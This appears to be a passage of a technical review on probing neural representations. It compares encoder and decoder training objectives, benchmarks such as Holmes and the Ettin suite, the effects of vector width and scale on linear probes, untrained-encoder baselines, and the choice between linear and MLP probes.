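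The design can't fully establish that interaction because no training objective is exactly the same in both architectures. Denoising is similar but not identical to masked language modelling, and the single-stack translation model also has to predict the source sentence, which the two-stack one only receives as input. Li and colleagues also probed the two architectures at different points. In the single-stack models they probed the last layer, whose output is turned directly into token predictions, while in the two-stack models they probed the end of the first stack, whose output passes through the second stack before the model predicts anything. This difference might partly explain why all the two-stack models beat all the single-stack ones under probing.

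The masked model's score of 37.9 on parts of speech also looks suspiciously low. Guessing each word's most common tag scored 89.9 on Zhang and Bowman's data, and although the tags and texts differ, a BERT-like model should not score so much lower. Li and colleagues trained every probe for ten passes at a single learning rate, which may have left the masked model's probe undertrained, as a fixed recipe did for BIOT. Fine-tuning, which updates all the network's weights for the task, raised the masked model's score to 96.0. In Spanish it then beat the causal model by 94.5 to 90.5, although the causal model had generally done better on this task under probing.

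The comparison between translation and denoising in two stacks is the most trustworthy result here because the data, architecture and readout all match and the ranking is the same after fine-tuning. However, each objective had only one pretraining run, and another random seed might have changed the size of the gap.

### Fifty-nine published models

Matched experiments are expensive, so they cover few models and few properties. *Holmes*, a 2024 benchmark by Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues, instead probes 59 models, nearly all trained by other groups, on 208 datasets that cover morphology (the form of words), syntax, semantics, reasoning and discourse. It trains linear probes on each model's last layer, with five seeds.

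Waldis and colleagues built the benchmark partly because readers couldn't assemble such a comparison from earlier papers. They reviewed 274 probing studies, which together covered 289 tasks and 161 models. Only three of the models had scores on more than a fifth of the tasks. Probing all the models with one procedure removes differences in dataset, split and probe, but the models still differ in how they were built and trained.

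**Architecture.** Waldis and colleagues compared five encoder-only and six decoder-only models with up to 220 million parameters. They scored each model by its winning rate, the share of comparisons with other models that it won. The encoder-only models won 52 percent and the decoder-only models 21 percent, and the gap was widest for morphology and syntax. BERT and RoBERTa (a later variant of BERT) beat even the 70-billion-parameter decoder-only Llama-2 on the part-of-speech tags of 20 very common words.

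This evidence is observational, and the decoder-only models differed from the others in objective, training text and tokeniser as well as architecture. The 208 datasets make the winning rates precise, but 11 models are few for separating the effects of so many differences. Waldis and colleagues suggest that decoder-only models do worse because a word's vector can't draw on the words after it. Zhang and Bowman's results support this explanation. Their forward-only language model trailed the bidirectional one by about 2 points on parts of speech and 8 to 9 on supertags, with the same training text. Missing context therefore plausibly causes part of the gap, but we can't tell how much from the 31-point difference in winning rates.

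Using the last layer may add to the gap. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) compares layers within models from the Qwen3, Llama3 and Gemma3 families, all recent and decoder-only. In every model, an intermediate layer gave better probe scores than the final layer, and the best layer was on average about 60 percent of the way through. Choosing the best layer instead of the last improved scores more for Qwen3 than for the other two families, and the improvement grew with model size within Qwen3 and Llama3. Last-layer probes may therefore change the ranking of models and underrate large models more than small ones, which matters for the comparison between BERT and the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2.

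The claim that size helps has better support because Waldis and colleagues also compared models within families. The Pythia models are all decoder-only and were trained on the same text in the same order, so they differ mainly in size and the training settings that go with it. Their winning rates rose with size from about 20 to 60 percent, and the improvement was most pronounced above half a billion parameters. In T5, an encoder-decoder family, they rose from about 40 to 70 percent. These increases are reasonable evidence that scale helps a last-layer linear probe, although larger models also give the probe longer vectors. The gap between the two families comes from another comparison of published models, which differ in objective, training text and architecture.

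**Instruction tuning.** Developers often train a finished language model further on examples of instructions and good responses. Waldis and colleagues compared 11 such models with the models they started from. On average, winning rates rose by 10 percent for morphology and 5 for syntax, and fell by 3 for semantics and 1 for discourse. This is the best-controlled of the three comparisons because each pair has the same architecture, size, tokeniser and original training, so a difference within a pair can only come from the extra training or from chance.

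The averages hide a lot of disagreement between pairs, though. Six of the tuned models gained overall and five lost. Four developers had tuned the same 13-billion-parameter Llama-2:

| Tuned version | Overall change in winning rate |
|---|---|
| Vicuna-v1.5 | +7% |
| Llama-2-Chat | +4% |
| Orca-2 | −3% |
| Tülu-2 | −4% |

"Instruction tuning" evidently covers too many different procedures to be treated as one. Waldis and colleagues point to the quality of the examples, since Vicuna was trained on about 125,000 good ones and Tülu-2 on about 330,000 weaker ones. Quality might be the reason, but the two sets also differ in size and content, so comparing Vicuna with Tülu-2 has the same problem as comparing BERT with GPT-2.

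### Suites built for comparison

The obvious remedy is to train models for the comparison. *Seq vs Seq* does this with the Ettin suite, which pairs encoder-only and decoder-only models. The models in each pair have the same size, number of layers, vector length and learning rate, and they learn from the same 2 trillion tokens. They differ in the objective (masked or causal) and in whether a token can draw on the tokens after it. The encoder-only model also needs a masking rate, which is 30 percent for most of training and 15 percent at the end.

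As with probes, identical training settings can favour one model over another. The Ettin recipe follows that of ModernBERT, an encoder-only model, so it may suit encoders better than decoders. But the suite's decoder-only models on average match or beat comparable open models such as SmolLM2 and Llama 3.2, so the recipe can't have reduced their performance much.

After fine-tuning on MNLI, an inference task like the one in Li and colleagues' study, the encoder-only model with 150 million parameters scored 89.2, and the decoder-only model with 400 million scored 88.2. So the advantage that Waldis and colleagues saw for encoder-only models also appears on this task when both kinds of model are trained on the same text. On generative tasks, the decoder-only models did better on average.

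In *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) trained 38 models with 210 million to 1 billion parameters. They trained all the models on the same samples in the same order, and used bidirectional attention in every fine-tuning run, whatever the pretraining objective. Masked language modelling generally did better at classifying sentences and answering questions, while causal language modelling did as well or better at labelling individual tokens.

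Which objective did better also depended on how long the models had trained. The causal models were ahead on sentence classification and question answering until about step 10,000 of 42,000, and the masked models overtook them later. Part of the reason may be that the same text gives a masked model fewer predictions to learn from. A causal model predicts every token, while a masked model with a 40 percent masking rate predicts 40 percent of them. In a single pass through the text, a researcher can match either the number of tokens read or the number predicted, but not both.

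The two projects reached different conclusions about whether a causal model is a good starting point for a masked one. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that switching a causal model to masked training worked better than giving a masked model the same extra training. In the Ettin suite, decoder-only models that switched to masked training still performed worse than models that had used it from the start. For example, the 400-million-parameter models scored 41.4 and 42.2 respectively on a retrieval task. *Seq vs Seq* attributes the difference to Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' shorter pretraining, which favours the causal objective because models trained with it learn faster from little data.

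That explanation is plausible, but the share of training spent on masking differs as well. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tried at most about 52 billion tokens of extra training after an initial 100 billion, so the switched model spent a third of its training on masking. The Ettin models switched for 50 billion tokens after 2 trillion, or about 2 percent of the total. The Ettin models also predicted each hidden token from the position before it, which isn't ordinary masked training. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) reports a benefit from causal training in another setting. It starts from finished ModernBERT-style models in French and English and compares further masked training with a causal phase followed by masked training. Because both versions start from the same weights, differences in their earlier training can't explain the result.

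The main results from Ettin and from Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues don't show what a probe would find, because they come from fine-tuned models or from decoder-only models that completed text directly. In Li and colleagues' study, the causal model scored higher than the masked one on parts of speech when probed but lower after fine-tuning, so fine-tuned scores are a poor guide to what a probe can extract from the frozen vectors. No probing study of the Ettin pairs seems to have appeared. The pairs would suit one well, provided the researcher tunes the probes separately for each model and tries several layers and readouts.

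### What each design permits

These studies fall on a ladder, from designs that leave almost everything free to designs that hold almost everything fixed:

| Design | What still differs | What a difference in score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Published models | Objective, text, amount of text, architecture, size, tokeniser | One model's vectors are better for this task and probe |
| Matched data | Objective, architecture, size, training settings | Different text is not the reason |
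| Matched data and architecture | Objective, and whatever has to change with it | The objective probably matters under this training recipe |
| Checkpoints of one run | Amount of training, and any scheduled changes | Further training made the property easier or harder to extract |
| Layers of one model | Depth | The property is easier to extract at one depth than at another |

Few studies match the architecture completely. Li and colleagues matched both data and architecture when they compared translation with denoising, but only data when they compared one-stack and two-stack models. In the Ettin pairs, the direction of attention changes with the objective, so comparing the models as trained can't show which of the two matters. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues came closer to separating them by letting every model attend in both directions during fine-tuning, although the causal models then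 had to adapt to context after each token, which they had never used.

Comparing checkpoints from one training run can show when a property becomes easy to extract, but not whether a model would have learned it sooner with another objective. These comparisons can also be confounded. The Ettin suite has 236 checkpoints per model, one every 8.5 billion tokens. For the first 1.7 trillion tokens, the mixture of text stays the same and, after a warm-up, so does the learning rate. Two checkpoints from that stretch therefore differ in little besides the amount of training. After that, the text improves in quality, the documents get longer and the learning rate falls, so a jump in probe scores between an early and a late checkpoint has several possible causes.

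Comparing layers of one model removes every difference in training, since all the layers come from the same run. But training may not be the reason a probe finds a property more easily in one layer than in another. In Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTMs, the first layer scored about 93.8 on parts of speech and the second about 90.4, because of how the network passes information upwards. A researcher who wants to credit training for a pattern across layers should check that an untrained copy doesn't have the same pattern.

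## Representation width, representation scale and untrained encoders

Changing the encoder usually changes the linear probe as well, because encoders often differ in the width and scale of their representations. A probe trained on 4,096-dimensional vectors has more than five times as many weights as one trained on 768-dimensional vectors. If one encoder's values are ten times larger than another's, a fixed penalty on large weights restrains its probe far less.

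### How many labellings a linear probe can fit

A counting result that Thomas Cover published in 1965 shows what the extra weights of a wider linear probe allow.

Take N points in d dimensions and label each one A or B. There are 2^N possible labellings, and Cover counted how many of them a linear boundary can separate without error. He assumed that the points are in general position, meaning that no three lie on one line, no four in one plane, and so on for every flat subspace smaller than the whole space. For a probe with an offset, the count is

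2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Four points in a plane give 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. If the points form a square, the two that fail are those that give opposite corners the same label.

Dividing the count by 2^N gives the chance that a random labelling is separable, and this equals the chance of getting at most d heads in N−1 coin flips. It is exactly one half when N = 2(d + 1), a number known as the probe's capacity. Suppose the training set has 4,000 examples. Then 3,999 flips give about 2,000 heads, with a standard deviation of 32, so the chance changes abruptly near a width of 2,000:

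| Width d | Capacity 2(d + 1) | Chance that 4,000 random labels are separable |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 1,538 | below 1 in 10^300 |
| 1,936 | 3,874 | 2% |
| 1,999 | 4,000 | 50% |
| 2,062 | 4,126 | 98% |
| 4,096 | 8,194 | 100% |

Random labels contain nothing to learn, so both probes would score about 50 percent on new examples. But the probe on 4,096 dimensions can fit any set of training labels perfectly. Only its penalty or stopping rule keeps it from memorising them, so those settings matter more for it than for the narrower probe.

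The result applies less often than the table suggests. Conneau and colleagues' tense task has 100,000 training sentences, and a probe would need vectors of nearly 50,000 numbers to have an even chance of fitting random labels for all of them. The vectors must also span their full space. Attaching a copy of each 768-number vector to itself doubles the width but doesn't let a linear probe draw any new boundaries. Real encoders fall between these cases. Their vectors often vary very little in many directions, and a penalty on the probe's weights discourages the large weights it would need to use those directions.

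### Wider vectors and higher scores

Published sentence encoders differ in width. *Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Sentence Embeddings* (Eger, Rücklé and Gurevych, 2019) lists encoders with 300 to 4,800 dimensions, and one set of random encoders with about 24,000. Researchers usually compared encoders by training a logistic regression on each one's frozen vectors for tasks such as classifying sentiment or question type. One encoder, InferSent, scored higher when its developers made it wider, and they suggested that classes are more likely to be linearly separable in more dimensions.

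Eger and colleagues then trained ordinary word vectors of increasing width on Wikipedia and averaged them over each sentence. The average score across six tasks rose with width, steeply at first and then more slowly. Two sentence encoders, USE (512 dimensions) and Sent2Vec (700), had little or no advantage over these averages at equal width. Their lead over the usual 300-dimensional averages therefore came largely from width rather than design.

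The rise could come from the probe's extra weights or from a real property of the encoder, since word vectors with more dimensions can store more about each word during training. Cover's result makes the first explanation plausible for small datasets, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two because both would produce a rising curve.

### Larger numbers weaken the penalty

The effect of scale follows exactly from the formula that a penalised probe minimises. It chooses weights w and an offset b to make

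Σ loss(y, w·h + b) + λ‖w‖²

as small as possible, where the sum runs over the training examples, y is the label, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Now multiply every vector h by a constant c:

Σ loss(y, w·(ch) + b) + λ‖w‖²

Define v = cw. Then w·(ch) equals v·h, and ‖w‖² equals ‖v‖²/c², so the probe is minimising

Σ loss(y, v·h + b) + (λ/c²)‖v‖²

Multiplying an encoder's vectors by c has the same effect on an L2-regularized probe as changing the penalty from λ to λ/c². If one encoder's vectors are ten times larger than another's but otherwise identical, a penalty of 1 on the larger vectors is equivalent to a penalty of 0.01 on the smaller ones.

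The problem remains without the penalty if the researcher trains the probe by gradient descent for a fixed time. The same substitution shows that v moves as though the learning rate were c² times larger. With the Adam optimiser, which rescales its steps, the factor is roughly c. Training can therefore end long before a probe on small vectors reaches its best weights.

This effect can be large. When Kutluozen and colleagues tuned the penalty, R² doubled for the untrained copy of the image encoder DINOv3-B/16. The vectors of untrained copies had 14 to 29 times less total variance than the pretrained encoder's, so a penalty of 1 restrained their probes as much as a penalty of 14 to 29 would have if the variances had been equal.

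Adding width can also have the same effect as increasing scale. In the earlier example, where each vector has a copy of itself attached, the probe can split each weight equally between the two copies. Its predictions stay the same, but the sum of squared weights halves. This is equivalent to halving the penalty coefficient λ or multiplying the original vectors by √2.

### Making the vectors comparable

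Researchers have several ways to reduce these differences, and most of them discard something:

| Step | What it makes equal | What it discards or leaves unequal |
|---|---|---|
| Divide all of an encoder's vectors by one number | Overall scale | Discards nothing, but leaves some directions with far more variance than others |
| Standardise each dimension | Variance of every dimension | Discards which dimensions varied most, and leaves wider vectors longer overall |
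| Scale each vector to length 1 | Length of every vector | Discards any information in the length |
| Tune the penalty for each encoder | Effect of overall scale | Leaves the number of weights unequal |
| Project to a common width | Number of weights | Discards whatever lies in the dropped directions |

Standardisation is the most common step, but it isn't enough when the widths differ. If every dimension has a variance of 1, a 4,096-dimensional vector has 5.3 times the total variance of a 768-dimensional one. Standardising the vectors with a copy attached, for example, leaves the penalty at λ/2.

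Standardising can also hurt, because it gives a dimension that held only slight noise the same variance as one that held most of the signal. Scaling vectors to length 1 can remove useful information. The average of many different word vectors tends to be shorter than the average of a few, so its length can help a probe predict the number of words in a sentence.

Eger and colleagues tested the effect of standardising each dimension and then scaling each vector to length 1. Most of their nine encoders improved on the supervised tasks, but by different amounts, and the ranking of three encoders changed. The effect was larger when they compared sentences by cosine similarity, which has no trained weights that could compensate. The gap between the best and worst encoders' correlations with human similarity judgements shrank from 0.29 to 0.09. They recommend treating normalisation as an on/off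 setting for each encoder and task, which is sensible as long as the researcher uses validation data to choose.

Tuning the penalty separately for each representation fully accounts for overall scale, because multiplying a representation by c simply multiplies the best penalty by c². The search range must be wide enough to include the new best value. Kutluozen and colleagues searched from 10⁻³ to 10⁵, which leaves ample room for a factor of 29.

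Projection is the only step in the table that gives both probes the same number of weights. The usual method is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the vectors vary most and keeps the first few. Dropping the rest can remove more information about a property from one encoder than from another, depending on which components carry it. In one set of the drawn scenes that Kutluozen and colleagues used, the pretrained encoder's first 17 components held 90 percent of the variance linked to the objects' positions. The untrained copies needed 55 to 59 components to reach the same share. Keeping 17 components from each encoder would match the widths but remove far more of the position-related variance from the untrained ones.

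Projection is more useful for checking whether a high score depends on width. In *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, Zare (2026) trained probes to tell which of two datasets a brain recording came from. The AUROC was 1.000 for all five encoders, and it didn't change when Zare reduced the vectors to 50 components. With shuffled labels it fell to about 0.5. The large number of dimensions therefore can't explain the result.

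Eger and colleagues advise comparing encoders of the same or similar size. If none exist, a researcher can tune the probe's penalty for each encoder and report scores both at the original widths and after projection to several common widths. If one encoder leads throughout, width is unlikely to explain its lead. If the lead disappears at a common width, it remains unclear whether the probe's extra weights produced it or the projection removed useful information.

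### Keeping the architecture and removing the training

An untrained encoder offers another way to hold width constant. Because it shares the trained encoder's architecture, the vector length, the number of layers, the tokeniser and the readout all match. Of the comparisons between encoders, this one comes closest to changing only what the network learned. Kutluozen and colleagues ran it for seven image encoders on the task of locating people and animals, with a penalty tuned for each:

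| Encoder | Width | R², pretrained | R², untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-S/16 | 384 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| DINOv3-B/16 | 768 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| DINOv3-L/16 | 1,024 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | 768 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| DeiT-B/16 | 768 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| CLIP-B/16 | 768 | 0.87 | 0.45 |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

From the narrowest to the widest of the three DINOv3 encoders, the untrained score rises by 0.29 and the pretrained score by only about 0.05, so the apparent benefit of pretraining shrinks from 0.41 to 0.17. Width may not be the only cause, since the larger models also differ in other ways. Untrained encoders that all have 768 dimensions score between 0.45 and 0.66, and width can't explain those differences.

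Kutluozen and colleagues shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels and trained a linear probe directly on the 3,072 raw colour values. The probe reached an R² of 0.995, higher than the score for any encoder in the table.

### Why random features work so well

Kutluozen and colleagues give a mathematical reason for the success of untrained encoders, based on earlier work on random features. Suppose each number in a representation comes from a function of the input with randomly drawn parameters. For a wide class of smooth targets, a linear probe that predicts the target almost perfectly will then exist, provided the representation is wide enough. A width of

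d ≥ kK²R² / (εδ)

is sufficient. Here k is the number of target properties, K is the largest value a feature can take (before a rescaling by 1/√d), and R measures how complicated the targets are as functions of the input. The probe's mean squared error is then at most ε, except with probability δ over the random draw.

The proof uses the fact that a target in this class equals the average, over all possible random features, of each feature multiplied by a suitable weight. The encoder has only d of these features, so the probe multiplies those d by the same weights and averages the results. The expected squared error of this estimate is at most K²R²/d for each property, or kK²R²/d summed over the k properties. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can greatly exceed its average, then gives the width in the formula. Halving the permitted error doubles the required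 width.

The theorem proves that good probe weights exist, but a researcher with few examples may not find them. It also assumes independently drawn features, whereas the outputs of a deep random network all depend on the same earlier layers. And R can be so large for a complicated property that no practical width would be enough. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the theorem matters at ordinary widths.

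Kutluozen and colleagues tested the effect of width in a simulation. They drew points from a square and turned each point's two coordinates into 256 numbers with randomly chosen cosine functions. They passed these numbers through a small network and trained a linear probe to recover the coordinates from its output. When the network's weights were random, the probe's R² rose steadily with width and reached about 1 at a width of about 100. From that width on, a network trained to output the coordinates did no better than the random one. In the table of image encoders, however, most untrained encoders still do worse than trained ones at widths of 384 to 1,024, so the width at which the two match depends heavily on the task.

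### Three further measurements

When the trained and untrained encoders tie, Kutluozen and colleagues propose measuring how the representation is organised:

- **Reverse predictivity.** Predict the representation from the properties with a linear map, and compute the share of its variance that the map explains.
- **Spectral concentration.** Take as many leading principal components as there are properties, rescale them to equal variance, and compute the average share of each that is linear in the properties.
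- **Transfer.** Train the probe under one condition, such as one drawing style, and test it under another.

For example, suppose a representation has 100 uncorrelated dimensions with equal variance. Two of them hold the two properties, and the other 98 hold unrelated information. An ordinary probe recovers the properties perfectly, but reverse predictivity is 2/100, or 0.02.

In the simulation, reverse predictivity distinguished the trained network from the random one at every width. At a width of 1,024, ordinary probes scored 1.000 on both networks, while reverse predictivity was above 0.99 for the network trained with a weight penalty and about 0.2 for the random one. The other two measurements distinguished the networks less well at that width. Spectral concentration was 1.00 for the trained network and 0.71 for the random one, and transfer to points near the edge of the square was 1.00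 for the trained network and 0.89 for the random one.

The pretrained image encoder DINOv3-B/16 had a reverse predictivity of 0.19, compared with 0.02 for its untrained copy. Twelve positions can explain at most the variance in the twelve largest principal components, and relative to that maximum the scores were 0.31 and 0.04. Spectral concentration was 0.26 for the pretrained encoder and 0.03 for the untrained one. When the drawing style changed, the correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.46 for the pretrained encoder and 0.10 for the untrained one. Pretraining evidently organised the representation more around the objects' positions, though most of its variance was still unrelated to them.

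These measurements don't rank encoders reliably on other data. On dSprites, a set of images of single simple shapes, the pretrained DINOv3 encoder had a better ordinary score than a random network (0.42 against 0.16) but far lower reverse predictivity (0.09 against 0.61). Kutluozen and colleagues point out that the position and size of a single object on a plain background account for much of the variation between the images, so a random network that stays close to its input scores well without having learned anything. On two of the six combinations of encoder and benchmark they tested, the sign of the difference depended on how they turned the properties into numbers.

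### Particle tracks, brain recordings and parts of speech

In applied work, comparison with an untrained encoder can reverse the conclusion about what produced a result. Wheeler, Kuchera and colleagues (2026), in *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments*, compared two networks on data from detectors that record a charged particle's path as a cloud of points. One was a convolutional ResNet with 21.4 million parameters. The other was a PointNet-style network with 83,840 parameters, which applies the same small network to each point and keeps the largest value of each output across the points.

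Both produce 512 numbers per event. Wheeler and colleagues standardised these and used linear probes with identical settings, so neither width nor overall scale differs between the encoders. They first trained each encoder on a simpler two-class task, from the same experiment for the magnesium and oxygen rows of the table and from the oxygen experiment for the boron row. The entries are accuracies in percent, averaged over five runs:

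| Probing task | Guessing | ResNet, untrained | ResNet, trained | PointNet, untrained | PointNet, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle type and energy, magnesium | 54.3 | 91.1 | 97.8 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Number of tracks, oxygen | 48.2 | 60.1 | 70.1 | 80.1 | 83.5 |
| Number of tracks, boron | 51.7 | 52.1 | 62.7 | 87.2 | 89.9 |

The untrained PointNet beats the trained ResNet on all three tasks. On the oxygen task, PointNet led by 20 points before training and 13 points after, so the ResNet gained more from training. Someone who compared only the trained encoders might have concluded that PointNet learns better.

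The near-perfect magnesium scores fit the theory of random features. Wheeler and colleagues labelled the magnesium events by marking off regions on a plot of each particle's range against its energy. The labels therefore depend on two simple quantities, which leaves little for training to improve.

Zare found that pretraining can raise a network's probe score on one task and lower it on another. REVE, an EEG encoder pretrained on more than 60,000 hours of recordings, had an AUROC of 0.793 for detecting seizures in 23 children, compared with 0.691 for the untrained version. But for sorting 1,187 Korean recordings into normal, mildly impaired and demented, the pretrained version scored 0.570 and the untrained one 0.667. Simple hand-designed features scored about 0.73 on that task in a separate analysis, so neither version was a good choice. Pretraining may have made the relevant signal harder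 to extract, or the probe's settings may have suited the untrained vectors better.

Untrained encoders have a particular advantage on text, because their outputs still identify the input word. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, examined how much this helps on 17 datasets. In edge probing, a probe labels a word, a phrase or a pair of phrases using only their vectors. They trained linear and MLP probes on the language models BERT and RoBERTa and on untrained copies of both. They then removed every test item that a probe could label correctly by memorizing it from the training set, where it appeared with only one label.

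On a dataset for dividing sentences into short phrases, this filter lowered the linear probe's accuracy by 12 percent of its original value for BERT and by 25 percent for the untrained copy. With an MLP probe, the drops were 10 and 32 percent. The untrained encoders lost more accuracy than the trained ones on 11 of the 17 datasets. On four of the other six, the filter removed few items, so it could hardly have changed the result.

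Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that the small gap between trained and untrained encoders in earlier work came largely from items on which knowing the word is enough. The filter removes exactly these items, which favours their conclusion to some extent. Filtering is appropriate for testing whether training taught the encoder to use context, but testing whether a trained encoder makes parts of speech easier to predict in ordinary text requires the unfiltered test set.

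### Which weights to randomise, and how many times

An encoder can be called "untrained" when all its weights are random, or when it keeps the trained token vectors and only the layers above them are random. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes experiments of both kinds. One experiment used linear probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the representations of their names in Pythia-160m, a small language model. The trained token vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Passing them through random layers lowered it to about 0.38 by the last layer, while the trained layers raised it slightly.

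If the experimenters had also randomised the token vectors, all of the trained model's R² would have seemed to come from its layers. Keeping the token vectors isolates what the layers add, whereas randomising everything tests the effect of all the training. In Conneau and colleagues' tense task, the untrained translation encoder received pretrained word vectors, so its tie with the trained encoder is evidence only about the layers above those vectors.

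The size of the random weights also matters. Many modern networks add each layer's output to its input, so small initial weights leave the input almost unchanged, while large ones mix it thoroughly. Dividing the final vectors by a constant can correct their overall scale but not this difference in mixing. Researchers should therefore use the initial weights that training started from, or at least the architecture's standard initialization, and report which they used.

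Some networks also store statistics from their training data. ResNet-50 uses batch normalisation, which subtracts a stored mean from each internal signal and divides by a stored standard deviation. In an untrained network these are placeholder values, so the signals can grow or shrink from layer to layer in a way they never would after training. Kutluozen and colleagues could have computed the statistics from their images, but the untrained network would then have learned something from data. They kept the placeholders and left ResNet-50 out of their counts, so its untrained score of 0.95 deserves less weight than the scores in the other rows of their table.

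A single random network may also be unusually good or bad. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes drawing B random networks, training a probe on each, and computing

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

With 20 randomly initialized encoders, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. With 100, the smallest is 0.0099, and the p-value exceeds 0.05 if five or more random encoders score at least as high as the trained one. This p-value accounts for variation in the random weights but not in the choice of test examples.

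*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compared BERT with 100 randomly initialized copies. Linear probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat chance at every layer, but the trained model did not score significantly higher than the random copies at any layer. For parts of speech, it scored significantly higher only in the middle layers.

### A tie does not mean that nothing was learned

The sentiment result is easy to overinterpret because the experiment may have been too small to detect a moderate advantage for BERT over the random networks. It used 1,000 sentences and trained each probe on 900 of them. BERT's vectors have 768 numbers, so by Cover's result a linear probe could fit practically any labelling of those 900 sentences if they were in general position. A probe with so many weights and so few examples gives noisy scores. BERT's advantage grew towards the later layers without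 reaching significance, and it might well do so with a larger dataset.

More data can also have the opposite effect, because it can let the probe on the untrained encoder catch up with the probe on the trained one. This happened with Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTMs when their probes had all the training sentences. Two encoders that score the same with one amount of data may therefore score differently with less.

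An untrained encoder can also match a pretrained one because of the properties chosen for probing. In an earlier benchmark of drawn faces, Kutluozen and colleagues found that an untrained encoder matched the pretrained one on face position, face size and skin colour, with an R² above 0.85. It failed on eye colour and on the shape and placement of the eyes and mouth, where its R² was at most 0.23, compared with 0.67 to 0.99 for the pretrained encoder. A study that probed only the large, simple properties would have found that pretraining made no difference.

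An encoder can learn a great deal in training and still get the same probe score as an untrained one. In the simulation with two coordinates, ordinary probes scored 1.000 on both the trained and the random network, although training had concentrated almost all of the trained network's variance on the coordinates. When the scores are equal, they cannot be used as evidence of learning. To claim that training made a difference, the researcher needs to show that the trained encoder does better on a harder property, with a different amount of probe data, or on another kind of measurement.

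## Comparing classifiers on one representation

A researcher can also keep the task and the encoder fixed and change only the probe. Both probes then receive the same vectors, so differences in width, scale or training text can't explain a gap between them. Suppose an MLP probe beats a linear one by ten points. The encoder may store the property in a nonlinear form that a linear probe can't separate. Or it may store only other information, from which the MLP computes the property itself. (The MLP may also have memorised more of the training set, which control tasks can test.)

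### Why accuracy can't separate the two readings

Suppose, to take an invented case, that a representation contains two numbers. The number a is 1 if a sentence's subject is plural and −1 if it is singular, and b does the same for the verb. The task is to predict whether subject and verb agree, and all four combinations are equally common:

| Subject | Verb | a | b | Agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
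| Singular | Singular | −1 | −1 | Yes |
| Singular | Plural | −1 | 1 | No |
| Plural | Singular | 1 | −1 | No |
| Plural | Plural | 1 | 1 | Yes |

Let a and b be the number of the subject and the verb, each coded as +1 or −1. A straight line can correctly classify at most three of the four combinations, and with plenty of data a logistic regression converges to a probability of one half for every sentence. An MLP can classify all four with two hidden units. One computes max(0, a + b) and the other max(0, −a − b), so their sum is 2 when subject and verb agree and 0 when they don't.

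A probe's score can't show whether the encoder or the MLP computed agreement. The encoder here recorded only two simpler properties, a and b, so the MLP seems to have computed agreement. But a second network could compute agreement itself, as a number c that is 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", and then store a and a × c. Because a × c equals b in every row of the table, the two networks produce identical vectors, and any probe gets the same score on both. They can differ only in how their later layers use the vectors, and a researcher has to intervene in the network to find that out, as Elazar and colleagues did.

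Real cases are just as ambiguous. On averaged word vectors, Conneau and colleagues' MLP beat their linear probe by 11.8 points at predicting sentence length, although nobody trained the averaging step to record length. The MLP may well have estimated the number of words from the averaged vector's norm, which a linear probe can't compute because it depends on the squares of the vector's components.

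### The case for simple probes

Alain and Bengio argue that a network's layers make information convenient to use, and that a probe should measure that convenience. They illustrate this with a picture of a lion next to a page of hexadecimal digits. The digits contain more information, but a person who needs to run away can only use the picture.

One reason to use linear probes on an image classifier is that its last layer is itself a linear classifier, so a linear probe on an earlier layer measures how well the network would do if it had to answer from that layer. Linear probes are also easier to train reliably. Training one with the usual cross-entropy loss is a convex problem, so there are no local minima in which the optimiser could get stuck, whereas an MLP probe's result can depend on its starting weights.

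This argument is strongest for the last layer. The output of a middle layer goes to further nonlinear layers, which may be able to use information that a linear probe misses. Alain and Bengio themselves describe linear separability in the middle layers as a by-product of training. A simple probe also does not guarantee that the network uses what the probe finds, as Elazar and colleagues showed with linear probes.

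### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should use the best probe they can train, however complex. They take the aim of probing to be an estimate of mutual information, which is the amount that a representation h reduces uncertainty about a label Y:

I(Y; h) = H(Y) − H(Y | h)

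H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label without the vector, and H(Y | h) is the uncertainty that remains with it, both in bits. Nobody knows the true probabilities behind H(Y | h), so the researcher uses the probabilities q(y | h) that a probe gives. The probe's cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ q(y | h) over examples, where y is the correct label. With unlimited test data,

cross-entropy = H(Y | h) + KL

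where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, so H(Y) minus the cross-entropy can't exceed the mutual information. Every probe gives a lower bound, and the probe with the lowest cross-entropy gives the tightest one. For English part-of-speech tags, H(Y) is 3.61 bits and the best probe on multilingual BERT had a cross-entropy of 0.23. BERT's vectors therefore carry at least 3.38 bits about the tags. A weaker probe with a cross-entropy of 0.40 (an invented figure) would have given a bound of 3.21, which is also true but less informative.

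On this view, the two interpretations of an MLP's lead do not conflict. The vectors in the agreement example carry one bit of information about agreement, regardless of which network produced them.

The same theory causes trouble for comparisons of encoders. According to the data-processing inequality, no function of some data can carry more information about a label than the data themselves. An encoder computes its vectors from a sentence s, so

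I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; s)

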